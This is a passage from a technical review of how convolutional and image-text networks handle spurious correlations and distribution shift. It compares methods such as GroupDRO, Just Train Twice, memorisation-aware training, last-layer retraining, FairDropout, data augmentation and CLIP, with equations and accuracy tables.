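| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

On CelebA, group weights made no difference until the network was prevented from fitting every training image, and then worst-group accuracy more than doubled. This supports the third step of the argument about lost structure, that a network stops changing once it has no loss left. The Waterbirds results are less clear-cut, because GroupDRO gained 17 points there even when the network fit the training data perfectly.

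In the ERM columns, by contrast, limiting the fit without changing the group weights lowered worst-group accuracy in all four cases. The early-stopped ERM network on Waterbirds classified only 7.1% of the worst group's training images correctly, so it must have relied almost completely on the background before it had memorised much. Training to the end with the same settings raised accuracy on new images of the worst group from 6.7% to 60.0%. The network therefore can't have fitted the exceptions only by their accidental details, because some of what it learned while fitting them carried over to new birds.

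Even with a strong penalty, GroupDRO's training accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points above its test accuracy, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant chosen on the validation set. For groups of 56 and 3,498 images, this term is about eight times as large for the smaller group, so training gives more weight to the group with the larger expected gap.

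### Just Train Twice

Labelling the group of every training image is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this by using a network's early mistakes to guess which images belong to the minority. They train a network by ERM for a small number of steps and collect the training images that it misclassifies, which form the error set $E$. They then train a new network with each image in $E$ counted $\lambda$ times:

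$$L(w) = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$.

Suppose that the first network makes the same mistakes on 1,000 training images as the cow and camel network in the first section's table. It misclassifies 50 images, 40 of them in the minority groups. With $\lambda = 20$, the minority groups' share of the training data rises from 8% to 43%, although the method also repeats ten majority images and fails to repeat half of the minority images.

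Training of the first network has to stop early because a network that has memorised its exceptions makes no mistakes on the training set, so the error set would be empty. Once the network has memorised them, the minority images can't be found by training error, whatever effect memorisation has on the network's features.

On two image datasets and two text datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap between ERM and GroupDRO. It also did much better than a related method that reselects the highest-loss images at each step instead of fixing the set once. Liu and colleagues still needed group labels on the validation images to choose the settings.

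### Memorisation-aware training

Bayat and colleagues designed memorisation-aware training (MAT) to counter the memorisation that they blame for failures under distribution shift. Predictions by a network that never trained on an image can show whether another network has memorised it, which training error can't. MAT has three stages.

1. Held-out predictions. Two networks each train on a random half of the training images and then classify the other half, so every image gets a prediction from a network that hasn't seen it. This procedure comes from an earlier method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), which also flips some training labels to strengthen whatever bias the networks have. Dividing the networks' scores by a temperature of 0.1 or less makes most of the predicted probabilities nearly 0 or 1.
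2. Calibration. MAT replaces these overconfident probabilities with observed frequencies. If the held-out networks predict "cow" for 500 images and 450 of those are cows, a prediction of "cow" comes to mean a probability of 0.9 for cow and 0.1 for camel.
3. The logit shift. A new network trains on all the images. During training, MAT adds the logarithms of the calibrated probabilities to the network's class scores (its logits) before converting them into probabilities.

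If $p(y' \mid x)$ is the held-out probability of class $y'$ and $p(y \mid y')$ is the share of images with that prediction whose true label is $y$, the calibrated probability and the new loss are

$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \sum_{y'} p(y \mid y')\, p(y' \mid x)$$

$$L_{\text{MAT}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log\, \text{softmax}\big(f(x_i) + \log \bar{p}(\cdot \mid x_i)\big)_{y_i}$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the list of the new network's class scores. At test time, the network classifies by $f$ alone.

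Take a network at the start of training that gives both classes equal scores. The shifts are log 0.9 for the class that the held-out network predicted and log 0.1 for the other:

| | Probability of the correct label | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, any image | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| MAT, held-out prediction right | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| MAT, held-out prediction wrong | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.9 |

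Suppose the background agrees with the label in 900 of 1,000 training images, and the held-out networks predict from the background alone. Under ERM, those 900 images push the network towards using the background with a total strength of 900 × 0.5 = 450, and the other 100 push against it with 100 × 0.5 = 50. Under MAT, the two totals are 900 × 0.1 = 90 and 100 × 0.9 = 90, so they cancel, while both groups still push the network towards using the animal's shape.

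Probability theory also explains this. If the background and the animal's appearance are independent once the label is known, the odds from each multiply. The shift already contains the odds from the background, so the network fits the labels best when its own scores contain only the evidence from the animal. Using the background as well would count it twice, turning odds of 9 to 1 into 81 to 1 and raising the loss on each minority image to about 4.4.

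MAT removes the shortcut's initial advantage, but its loss does not prevent memorisation. A network could still fit the minority images by their accidental details, and it would have to do so even more strongly than under ERM. MAT also uses only one of the two parts of a memorisation score, the accuracy on an image left out of training. An image that contradicts the shortcut therefore gets a large loss whether or not the final network would have memorised it.

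### What MAT achieved

Bayat and colleagues tested MAT with a pretrained ResNet-50, using group labels only on the validation images. They tried 16 random combinations of settings and ran the best one ten times. The table compares it with ERM, GroupDRO (which also used group labels in training) and four other methods, whose figures come from earlier papers:

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
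|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 97.3% | 47.2% | 95.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 91.2% | 77.2% | 85.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| GroupDRO | 86.5% | 90.2% | 88.3% | 93.1% |
| Logit Correction | 90.5% | not given | 88.1% | not given |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | 90.4% | 94.2% | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| MAT | 88.1% | 90.4% | 90.5% | 92.4% |

Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased network and gives more weight to the images that network gets wrong. Much like MAT, Logit Correction uses a biased network to shift the scores of another. It also blends images from minority and majority groups. Automatic Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, with more weight on poorly predicted images.

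MAT raised worst-group accuracy by 15.5 points on Waterbirds and by 43.3 points on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by 6.9 and 3.2 points, as expected if the network stopped using a background that is usually right. MAT had the best result on CelebA, but two other methods did about two points better on Waterbirds, where the standard deviations were around one point. When even the validation images had no group labels, MAT scored 88.1% and 89.9% on the worst groups, compared with 66.4% and 54.3% for ERM. With group labels for validation, MAT gained 6.7 and 4.5 points on the other two datasets, but these contain text, so they provide little evidence about convolutional networks.

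Bayat and colleagues also checked whether MAT reduces memorisation. They used TRAK to estimate each training image's influence on its own prediction, or self-influence, without retraining the network many times. In the network trained with ERM on Waterbirds, minority images had higher self-influence than majority images. In the network trained with MAT, the scores were lower overall and similar across groups.

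They take this as evidence that reducing memorisation improved generalisation, but better generalisation could just as well have lowered the memorisation scores. Any method that teaches a network to recognise waterbirds on land will raise its accuracy on such images when they are left out of training, so their memorisation scores will fall even if the method does nothing to limit memorisation. GroupDRO, which has no component aimed at memorisation, also lowered self-influence in the minority groups, most clearly for waterbirds on land.

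### Retraining only the last layer

GroupDRO, Just Train Twice and MAT change the whole network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduces deep feature reweighting (DFR), which changes only the final classifier. DFR trains a network by ERM, freezes every layer but the last, and fits a new last layer on held-out images in which all groups are equally common. It can therefore distinguish the strong version of the claim from the weak one.

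Fazla and Hashemi quote a worst-group accuracy of 92.1% for DFR on Waterbirds, higher than any in the table above, and an average accuracy of 96.7%. As Kirichenko and colleagues concluded, the ERM network had learned core features as well as spurious ones. This result fits the weak version and is evidence against the strong one.

Netrapalli similarly reports in *Towards neural networks robust to distribution shifts* that the features in a network's inner layers were sufficient for new distributions, but the final classifier trained by ERM used them badly. He and his collaborators suggest this happens because non-robust features dominate and because the network contains many copies of the simple ones. The copies matter because of the preference for small weights described in the previous section. If the background appears in 25 features of size 1, a weight of 1/25 on each gives a total effect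 of 1, and the squared weights sum to 25 × (1/25)² = 0.04. A single core feature of the same size needs a weight of 1 to have that effect, which gives a squared weight of 1. Copying a feature 25 times therefore has the same effect as making it five times as large. The two methods they built on this idea raised accuracy by up to 1.5% over the previous best on DomainBed, a benchmark that tests models on new domains.

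The most important reply to the last-layer result is that the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. *FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) cites earlier evidence that ImageNet features transfer well to Waterbirds without further training of the inner layers, and suggests that this may explain DFR's high score there. If so, the experiment shows that ERM on biased data preserves useful features the network already had, but not that ERM would learn them without pretraining.

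Last-layer retraining (DFR) doesn't always match the accuracy of training the whole network. On images of coloured digits, where colour agrees with the label for 99.5% of the training images, Fazla and Hashemi list a worst-group accuracy of 74.2% for DFR and 81.5% for a network trained throughout with balanced groups. On UrbanCars-B, a dataset of car images, DFR scored 77.5%, and a network trained only on a small balanced subset scored 84.0%. On these datasets, the networks retrained with DFR had evidently learned core features, but those features were less complete or harder to use than they could have been.

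The second stage of DFR also needs images that the inner layers haven't memorised. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) therefore trains the inner layers on one part of the training set and the classifier on another. The method did consistently well against GroupDRO and Just Train Twice, and its only extra setting is the fraction of labels in each part.

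### Neurons reserved for memorising

FairDropout lets the network memorise and then tries to remove what it memorised. Nanfack and Belilovsky adapted it from a method for wrongly labelled data. They divide the neurons (in a convolutional layer, the feature maps) at one point in the network into a shared set, which is active for every image, and a memorising set. Each training image also uses a fixed random selection of the memorising neurons. For example, if 20% of 1,000 neurons are shared and each image uses 20% of the rest, there are 200 shared neurons, and each image also uses 160 of the other 800. At test time, FairDropout switches off all 800, and the network classifies using only the shared neurons. The hope is that details of a single image will end up in neurons that only some images use.

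Before building the method, the researchers looked for memorisation in a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA by ERM. For 100 minority images and 100 others, they switched off the most critical neurons one after another until the prediction changed. This took fewer neurons for minority images, which might mean that a few neurons had memorised those images, or that the network's predictions for them were less confident to begin with. The researchers also switched off the critical neurons for each minority image and measured accuracy on new images. Worst-group accuracy improved in about 75% of cases.

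They then trained a ResNet-50 on CelebA with FairDropout and evaluated the same network in two ways. With the memorising neurons on, its worst-group accuracy levelled off at about 45%, much like that of ERM. With them off, it settled at about 80%. In a broader comparison with pretrained ResNet-50 networks and no group labels for training or validation, they report these worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | ERM | FairDropout | DFR | FairDropout, then DFR |
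|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 69.1% | 75.6% | 73.7% | 77.6% |
| Waterbirds | 57.6% | 77.8% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| MetaShift (cats indoors, dogs outdoors) | 82.1% | 85.9% | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | 68.6% | 70.6% | 67.1% | 70.3% |

The ERM figures for CelebA and Waterbirds may be swapped, since the paper's own ERM curve for CelebA levels off near 45%, far below 69.1%. If so, the gain over ERM is 18.0 points on CelebA and 8.7 on Waterbirds, instead of 6.5 and 20.2. DFR's weak results on the last two datasets don't show that the features were missing, because DFR had to balance classes instead of groups here, which leaves much of the spurious correlation in place. The last column shows that retraining the last layer worked better on FairDropout's features than on ERM's for all four datasets, so ERM's inner layers had room for improvement.

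FairDropout leaves the loss and the weight of each image unchanged, so among these methods it provides the best evidence that memorisation causes some of the failures. But with a setting of 0.2, each memorising neuron is active for a fifth of the training images, or about 32,500 in CelebA. A neuron shared by so many images can encode a general rule, including the shortcut from sex to hair colour, so switching it off may remove part of the shortcut as well as memorised details. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA also rose from 56.1% to 71.7% as the proportion of shared neurons fell from 0.5 to 0.2. That gain could come from a smaller network's effect on the shortcut itself. Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge that they have not thoroughly tested their assumption that the shared neurons memorise less.

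### Large learning rates

Large learning rates make networks rely less on shortcuts, although they weren't designed to prevent memorisation. Barsbey and colleagues trained a range of networks at different learning rates, including a convolutional network similar to VGG11, ResNets with 18 and 50 layers, and a wider ResNet with 101. They tested the networks on images with planted shortcuts, such as pairs of handwritten digits where the brighter digit usually agrees with the label. In these datasets, 2.5% or 10% of the training images contradicted the shortcut. Larger learning rates helped across these datasets, up to the point where training became unstable. They report the same pattern on CelebA for a Swin Transformer, which isn't convolutional.

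They explain this by the size of the network's scores. Early in training, every network follows the shortcut. With a large learning rate, the scores also grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident in its wrong answers on the exceptions. Suppose the correct class leads by $k$ on majority images and trails by $k$ on the exceptions, which make up 2.5% of the data:

| Lead $k$ | Loss on a majority image | Loss on an exception | Exceptions' share of the total loss |
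|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 95% |

With a large learning rate, the network's scores grow quickly, and the exceptions to the shortcut come to dominate the updates, which disrupt the parts of the network that rely on it. With a small learning rate, the scores grow slowly, and the network can keep the shortcut while it memorises the exceptions. In experiments with an 18-layer ResNet, accuracy on unbiased test images correlated very strongly with the exceptions' peak share of the training loss. The correlation fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the learning rate could affect both separately.

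Most of these networks trained until they classified every training image correctly, at both small and large learning rates, so fitting all the exceptions doesn't by itself cause the failure. How the network fits them matters, and the experiments suggest that this depends on how strongly the exceptions influence training before the loss gets close to zero.

### Keeping a tenth of the training data

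Fazla and Hashemi kept ERM but trained on a small subset of the images, which they selected using a proxy that takes less compute than the memorisation score. The proxy is each image's loss summed over all epochs, which earlier work had shown to bound the memorisation score from above. A single total would mostly reflect whether the background agrees with the label, so they compute two. The first comes from a network that they push towards the shortcut by giving more weight, after each epoch, to the images with the lowest loss. The second comes from a network that trains with the first network's log-probabilities added to its output scores, as in MAT, and so has to rely on the bird.

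They sort the images into two clusters by their losses under the biased network. The selection begins with images from the high-loss cluster, which mostly contradict the shortcut. It then fills the remaining places from the other cluster, spread evenly over easy and hard birds. For Waterbirds they kept 10% of the data, or about 480 images, and trained a ResNet-50 on them:

| Training images | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average |
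|---|---|---|
| All, with balanced classes | 81.2% | 98.0% |
| All, with balanced groups | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Random 10% | 62.2% | 96.7% |
| Random 10% with balanced groups | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| 10% chosen by the two scores | 91.9% | 92.8% |

The method removes mostly majority images and keeps those that a standard network would be most likely to memorise. A ResNet-50 can easily memorise 480 images, so the gain can't come from making memorisation harder. A better explanation, based on the mathematical models, is that the shortcut is no longer useful once the exceptions are common. A random subset with balanced groups did slightly better without any measure of memorisation, but it required group labels.

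On two other datasets, using the scores seems to improve results. The selected subset reached 79.4% on MetaShift, against 70.1% for the balanced random subset, and 83.4% on the coloured digits, against 71.7%. The second difference is uncertain because the balanced subset's result on the digits varied by almost 14 points between runs. On UrbanCars-B, the two subsets performed almost equally.

### Less memorisation or more weight on the minority?

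GroupDRO and Just Train Twice explicitly give minority examples more weight, and training on selected subsets does so by removing majority examples. Barsbey and colleagues conclude that large learning rates do so through the loss. The method of You and colleagues has a similar effect, because it implicitly gives more weight to the images with the highest loss. It trains a network to produce the same features as a copy of itself with 0.01% of its channels switched off. They don't report switching off random channels instead, which would have shown whether the choice of channels mattered.

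MAT looks different because it shifts scores instead of weighting images, and Bayat and colleagues argue that the difference is fundamental. In a small simulation with 100 points, reweighting changed the path of a linear classifier but not its final state, the max-margin solution, while a shift led to another solution. But the shift in that simulation grew in proportion to the classifier's weights. The shift in MAT comes from networks that have finished training, so it stays fixed. If $m$ is the lead of the correct class and $s$ is the shift in its favour, the loss on a confidently classified image is approximately

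$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(m+s)}\right) \approx e^{-s} \cdot e^{-m}$$

which is the ordinary loss multiplied by a weight of $e^{-s}$. With calibrated probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, $s$ is log 9 for majority images and −log 9 for minority images, so their weights are 1/9 and 9. Late in training, MAT therefore amounts to giving each minority image 81 times the weight of a majority image.

Experiments also suggest that reweighting the training examples accounts for much of the gain. Bayat and colleagues compared MAT with a method that uses XRM's held-out mistakes to guess the groups and then applies GroupDRO. Both reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% on Waterbirds, while on CelebA MAT reached 89.9% and the other method 89.1%. According to work reviewed in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022), even balancing the classes, without trying to find the minority groups, can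 improve worst-group accuracy under ordinary ERM.

GroupDRO's results on CelebA are a reason not to dismiss memorisation altogether, since giving extra weight to the worst-performing groups had no effect as long as the network could fit every training image. But the experiment's limits on fitting were crude, because a strong penalty or a short training run restricts everything a network learns, including core features.

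A better control would change how easily a network can memorise without changing the weight of any image or the strength of the shortcut. For example, each training image could have its own faint random pattern that stays the same in every epoch. Test images would have new patterns. In a comparison group, each training image would get a new pattern in every epoch, so the images would be equally noisy but the patterns would not help the network memorise them. If memorisation causes the failure, ERM should do worse on the minority groups when trained with fixed patterns than with changing ones.

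Repeating both conditions with balanced group weights would distinguish between the two explanations. If the weights help equally with fixed and changing patterns, and the type of pattern makes no difference by itself, the methods in this section work by giving the minority more influence. If fixed patterns cancel most of the benefit of the weights, memorisation had been keeping the network reliant on the shortcut.

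## Changes to data, pretraining and architecture

If memorised exceptions keep a network from using core features, then a remedy that leaves memorisation alone shouldn't achieve much. Researchers have tried many such remedies, altering the training images, pretraining on far larger collections and redesigning parts of the network. Some of these changes help a good deal, but usually with only one kind of shift. The kinds of shift each change helps with are evidence about the rival explanations.

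### Stylised images and mixed augmentations

Stylised training removes texture as a cue. Geirhos and colleagues, who devised the cue-conflict test, rendered each ImageNet photograph once in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept its label. The new texture doesn't predict the class, so relying on it doesn't help ERM reduce the training loss.

A ResNet-50 trained only on the repainted pictures classified 60.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the usual network. Its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C was 77.3%, no better than the usual network's 76.7%, even though its shape bias was 81%. Training on photographs and repainted pictures together gave 74.6% accuracy on photographs and a corruption error of 69.3%. The variety of the images therefore seems to have mattered more than shape bias itself. Training on repainted pictures didn't help with blur,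 perhaps because paintings are full of sharp edges.

AugMix, one of the two methods behind the earlier gains on ImageNet-R, creates variety without paintings. It runs a photograph $x$ through three random chains of simple operations, such as rotating it or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results with the original:

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k\, c_k(x)$$

Here $c_k$ is a chain of operations, the random weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The loss also includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the network's predictions for the original and for two such blends, so the network has to give all three similar answers. DeepAugment, the other method, passes photographs through an image-to-image network whose weights it has randomly disturbed. Hendrycks and colleagues measured these errors for a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs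 and on the renditions in ImageNet-R:

| Training | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% |
| With stylised images | 8.5% | 58.5% |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% |

Even the best combination still misclassified more than half of the renditions, and none of the augmentations tried on French shopfronts helped much there.

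It's also doubtful that stylised training teaches a network the overall shape of objects. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?*, tested this with an odd-one-out task. They took an ImageNet photograph and synthesised two images with the same local texture but a scrambled layout. The network had to pick the original as the odd one out. If $F_i$ is the network's final feature vector for image $i$, its choice is the image with the largest average distance from the other two:

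$$D_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i}\big(1 - \cos(F_i, F_j)\big)$$

Suppose the original image has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each of the two scrambled images, which have a similarity of 0.8 with each other. The original's average distance from the other two images is then 0.5, and each scrambled image's is 0.35, so the network correctly picks the original as the odd one out. A network that responded only to texture would represent all three images about equally similarly and would be right a third of the time.

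People chose correctly in 85.5% of trials and an ordinary ResNet-50 in 69.4%. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images scored only 52.6%, although it scored highest of all the models on the cue-conflict test. Wen and colleagues conclude that it had learned to ignore style but relied on local details, such as an owl's eye, instead of the whole. However, they synthesised the scrambled images by matching the features of a convolutional network, VGG, which may make the task harder for networks with similar features.

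Heavy augmentation can hinder memorisation. Sablayrolles and colleagues found that adding mirrored and shifted copies halved the number of images a network could memorise. Reduced memorisation is less likely to explain the gain from stylised training, because each photograph had one fixed repainted version. The same brushstrokes appeared in every epoch, so the network could have memorised them as easily as any other detail. The gain probably comes from making texture less predictive of the class.

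### A penalty on local cues

Instead of changing the images, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, changed the loss. They reasoned that a small patch of fur or grass shouldn't be enough to identify an object. Their method attaches a side classifier $h$ to an early layer $g$ and has it predict the label from each position of the feature maps separately. The side classifier learns to predict as well as it can, while the rest of the network trains against it:

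$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\big(f(g(x)), y\big) - \frac{\lambda}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \ell\big(h(g(x)_p), y\big)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the rest of the network, $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss, $P$ the number of positions and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The first term trains the network to classify correctly. The second penalises early features that reveal the class at any single position, so that the later layers have to combine information from several places.

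The penalty can do little about memorised details. The side classifier applies the same weights at every position of every image. With 64 feature maps and ten classes, it has 64 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 650 parameters, which is far too few to store thousands of individual pictures. It can detect only local cues that many images share. Wang and colleagues also trained the network normally before switching the penalty on, for example for 250 epochs on CIFAR-10. By then the network had presumably fitted most of its exceptions.

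On CIFAR-10, a ResNet's accuracy on negative images rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, and its average over four changes of colour and texture rose from 63.9% to 66.3%. They also used PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each network trained on three of the four styles and was tested on the remaining one:

| | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
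| AlexNet | 63.3% | 63.1% | 87.7% | 54.0% | 67.0% |
| AlexNet with the penalty | 66.9% | 67.1% | 88.6% | 62.6% | 71.3% |

Most of the benefit was on sketches, the only style without colour, which fits the idea that the penalty discourages reliance on colour. However, the paper's text gives the improvement over AlexNet as only 2%, and the AlexNet figures in the table come from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

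The penalty gave only a small gain on a larger task. Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,000 black-and-white sketches of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the penalty raised AlexNet's accuracy on it from 12.0% to 13.1%. The penalised network correctly classified 1,617 sketches that the original got wrong, but misclassified 1,098 that the original got right. Adding data augmentation to the penalty raised accuracy to 14.9%. Wang and colleagues warn that the penalty can lower ordinary accuracy when local patterns indicate the class, as texture often does.

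### Anti-aliased subsampling

Anti-aliasing is meant to reduce the sensitivity to one-pixel shifts by blurring each feature map before the network subsamples it. For example, shifting the row 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 one position to the left gives 0 0 1 0 0 0 0. If the network keeps only positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the remaining values add up to 0 in the first row and 1 in the second. A blur that replaces each value with a weighted average of itself (weight ½) and its two neighbours (¼ each) turns the rows into 0 0 ¼ ½ ¼ 0 0 and 0 ¼ ½ ¼ 0 0 0. Keeping the same positions then leaves 0 ¼ ¼ 0 and 0 ½ 0 0, which both add up to ½.

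In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Richard Zhang (2019) added a blur before subsampling in standard networks. For max pooling, he took the maximum at every position, blurred the result, then subsampled it. With the blur, the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 rose from 76.2% to 77.0%. The share of images it classified the same way after two different shifts rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, which reduced inconsistent classifications by about a fifth. He also found the networks more stable under image corruptions.

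Later nonlinear steps cause some of the inconsistency that remains after anti-aliasing. Anti-aliasing also doesn't make a network rely on the cow rather than the grass, because it blurs the responses to both in the same way. But it does reduce the inconsistency without changing the training images or the loss, which fits Azulay and Weiss's result for a network without subsampling.

### More combinations, same number of images

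Augmented images differ from ordinary ones in many ways at once, so it's hard to tell which difference helps. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) varied only the number of category-viewpoint combinations in the training set.

One of their datasets, iLab, contains photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. They used six categories, such as bus and tank, and six viewing angles, which make a grid of 36 combinations. They reserved six combinations for testing, one in each row and column, so that every category and angle still appeared in training. The networks trained on some or all of the other 30 combinations, always with 70,000 images in total, so each combination had about 3,900 images when 18 were used and about 2,300 when all 30 were.

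As the number of training combinations grew, accuracy on the reserved combinations rose substantially, while accuracy on new images of the training combinations fell somewhat. Because a larger selection could also contain angles closer to the reserved ones, Madan and colleagues repeated the experiment starting with the closest angles and adding ever more distant ones. Accuracy on the reserved combinations still rose. The pattern held for five types of convolutional network and six datasets, including computer-rendered street scenes with cars. In his thesis, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Madan argues more generally that data diversity matters for such generalisation, alongside scale and architecture.

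Architecture made a difference too. The networks had to name both the category and the viewpoint, and two separate networks, one for each task, did much better than a single network with shared layers on combinations held out of training. The shared network did as well or slightly better on combinations seen in training. Separate networks with an eighth as many neurons still beat an enlarged shared one on the held-out combinations, so size doesn't explain their advantage.

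To find out why, the researchers scored each neuron in the last convolutional layer. For a neuron that responds mainly to one category, let $\hat{a}$ be its average response to that category, $\bar{a}$ its average response to the others, and $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ its largest and smallest responses to the preferred category across viewpoints. Its specialisation is

$$\Gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{a} - \bar{a}}{\hat{a} + \bar{a}} \cdot \big(1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min})\big)}$$

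A neuron that responds at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 to buses from three angles, and at 0.1 on average to other vehicles, scores √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8. One that responds at 1.0 to buses from the front and not at all from another angle scores 0, however selective it is. Median specialisation and accuracy on reserved combinations both rose with the number of combinations, and both were higher in separate networks. This is a correlation, but it makes sense because a network that has to report only the category can discard the viewpoint.

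These networks had no pretraining, unlike most of those tested on Waterbirds and CelebA. Ordinary training on labels was therefore enough to produce features that worked for unseen combinations, which counts against the strong version of the claim as a general rule. If the networks fitted their training images equally well throughout, their average memorisation score rose as accuracy on the reserved combinations improved, and so did the gap between training and test accuracy on familiar combinations.

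### Why image-text models are robust

The largest gains in effective robustness on ImageNet's shifted test sets came from CLIP and similar models, which learn from images and captions collected from the web. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together. Given $N$ images and their captions, it computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between image $i$ and caption $j$ and minimises

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

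together with the same expression with images and captions exchanged. This is called a contrastive loss, because it raises the similarity of each image to its own caption and lowers its similarity to the others. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow". Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, whereas CLIP loses about 6.

CLIP differs from ordinary classifiers in several respects, and Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested them separately:

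- Size of the training set: earlier studies had shown that training on a random subset lowers a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness.
- Captions: the group recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They trained one ResNet-50 on the captions, as CLIP does, and another on the class labels of the same photographs. Both lay on roughly the same line, far below CLIP.
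- Phrases used for classification: over a hundred variations changed accuracy, but they didn't add robustness beyond what the change in accuracy would explain.
- Contrastive loss: networks trained on ImageNet with other contrastive methods showed little or no effective robustness.

To test the remaining explanation, the images themselves, Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on 15 million Flickr photographs without their captions, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness and that captions help only by making it easy to collect diverse images. They also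 cite CLIP's developers, who found that architecture and model size made no difference to robustness.

The experiments show that the choice of training images affects robustness, but not why. A year later, *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still described the source of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Varied photographs might teach a network more general features, or the web collection might contain sketches and paintings like those in the test sets, in which case the test images aren't shifted from the training data.

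### Renditions in web data

The narrowest form of this worry is that CLIP was trained on near-copies of the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for such copies in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while the ImageNet training set contained near-duplicates of 0.04%. Similar images clearly helped, since CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates.

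For each test image, they then found the most similar image in the ImageNet training set and removed every LAION image that was closer to the test image than that one. A CLIP model retrained on the remaining LAION images lost only a little accuracy on the corresponding test sets. So near-copies of test images, which a network could exploit by memorising them, explain little of CLIP's performance.

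This procedure removes individual look-alikes but leaves other drawings and paintings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed the whole style in a second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, trained classifiers on some of them, and applied the classifiers to a deduplicated version of LAION. At least 7.9% of its images, or 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of the ImageNet training set. Renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the collection from the 2023 study after its look-alikes were removed.

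The group then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on test sets of photographs and on test sets of renditions:

| Training images | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% |
| Random web images | 37.6% | 40.7% |

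Removing renditions from training nearly halved accuracy on renditions and hardly affected accuracy on photographs. Many of the test sets contained some images of the wrong style, and when the researchers filtered these out, the model trained only on photographs scored 17.8% on renditions. They conclude that web-scale training creates an illusion of generalisation to new styles. This finding supports the doubt that Hendrycks and colleagues raised and makes very high scores on ImageNet-R, such as CoCa's, hard to interpret as evidence of robustness.

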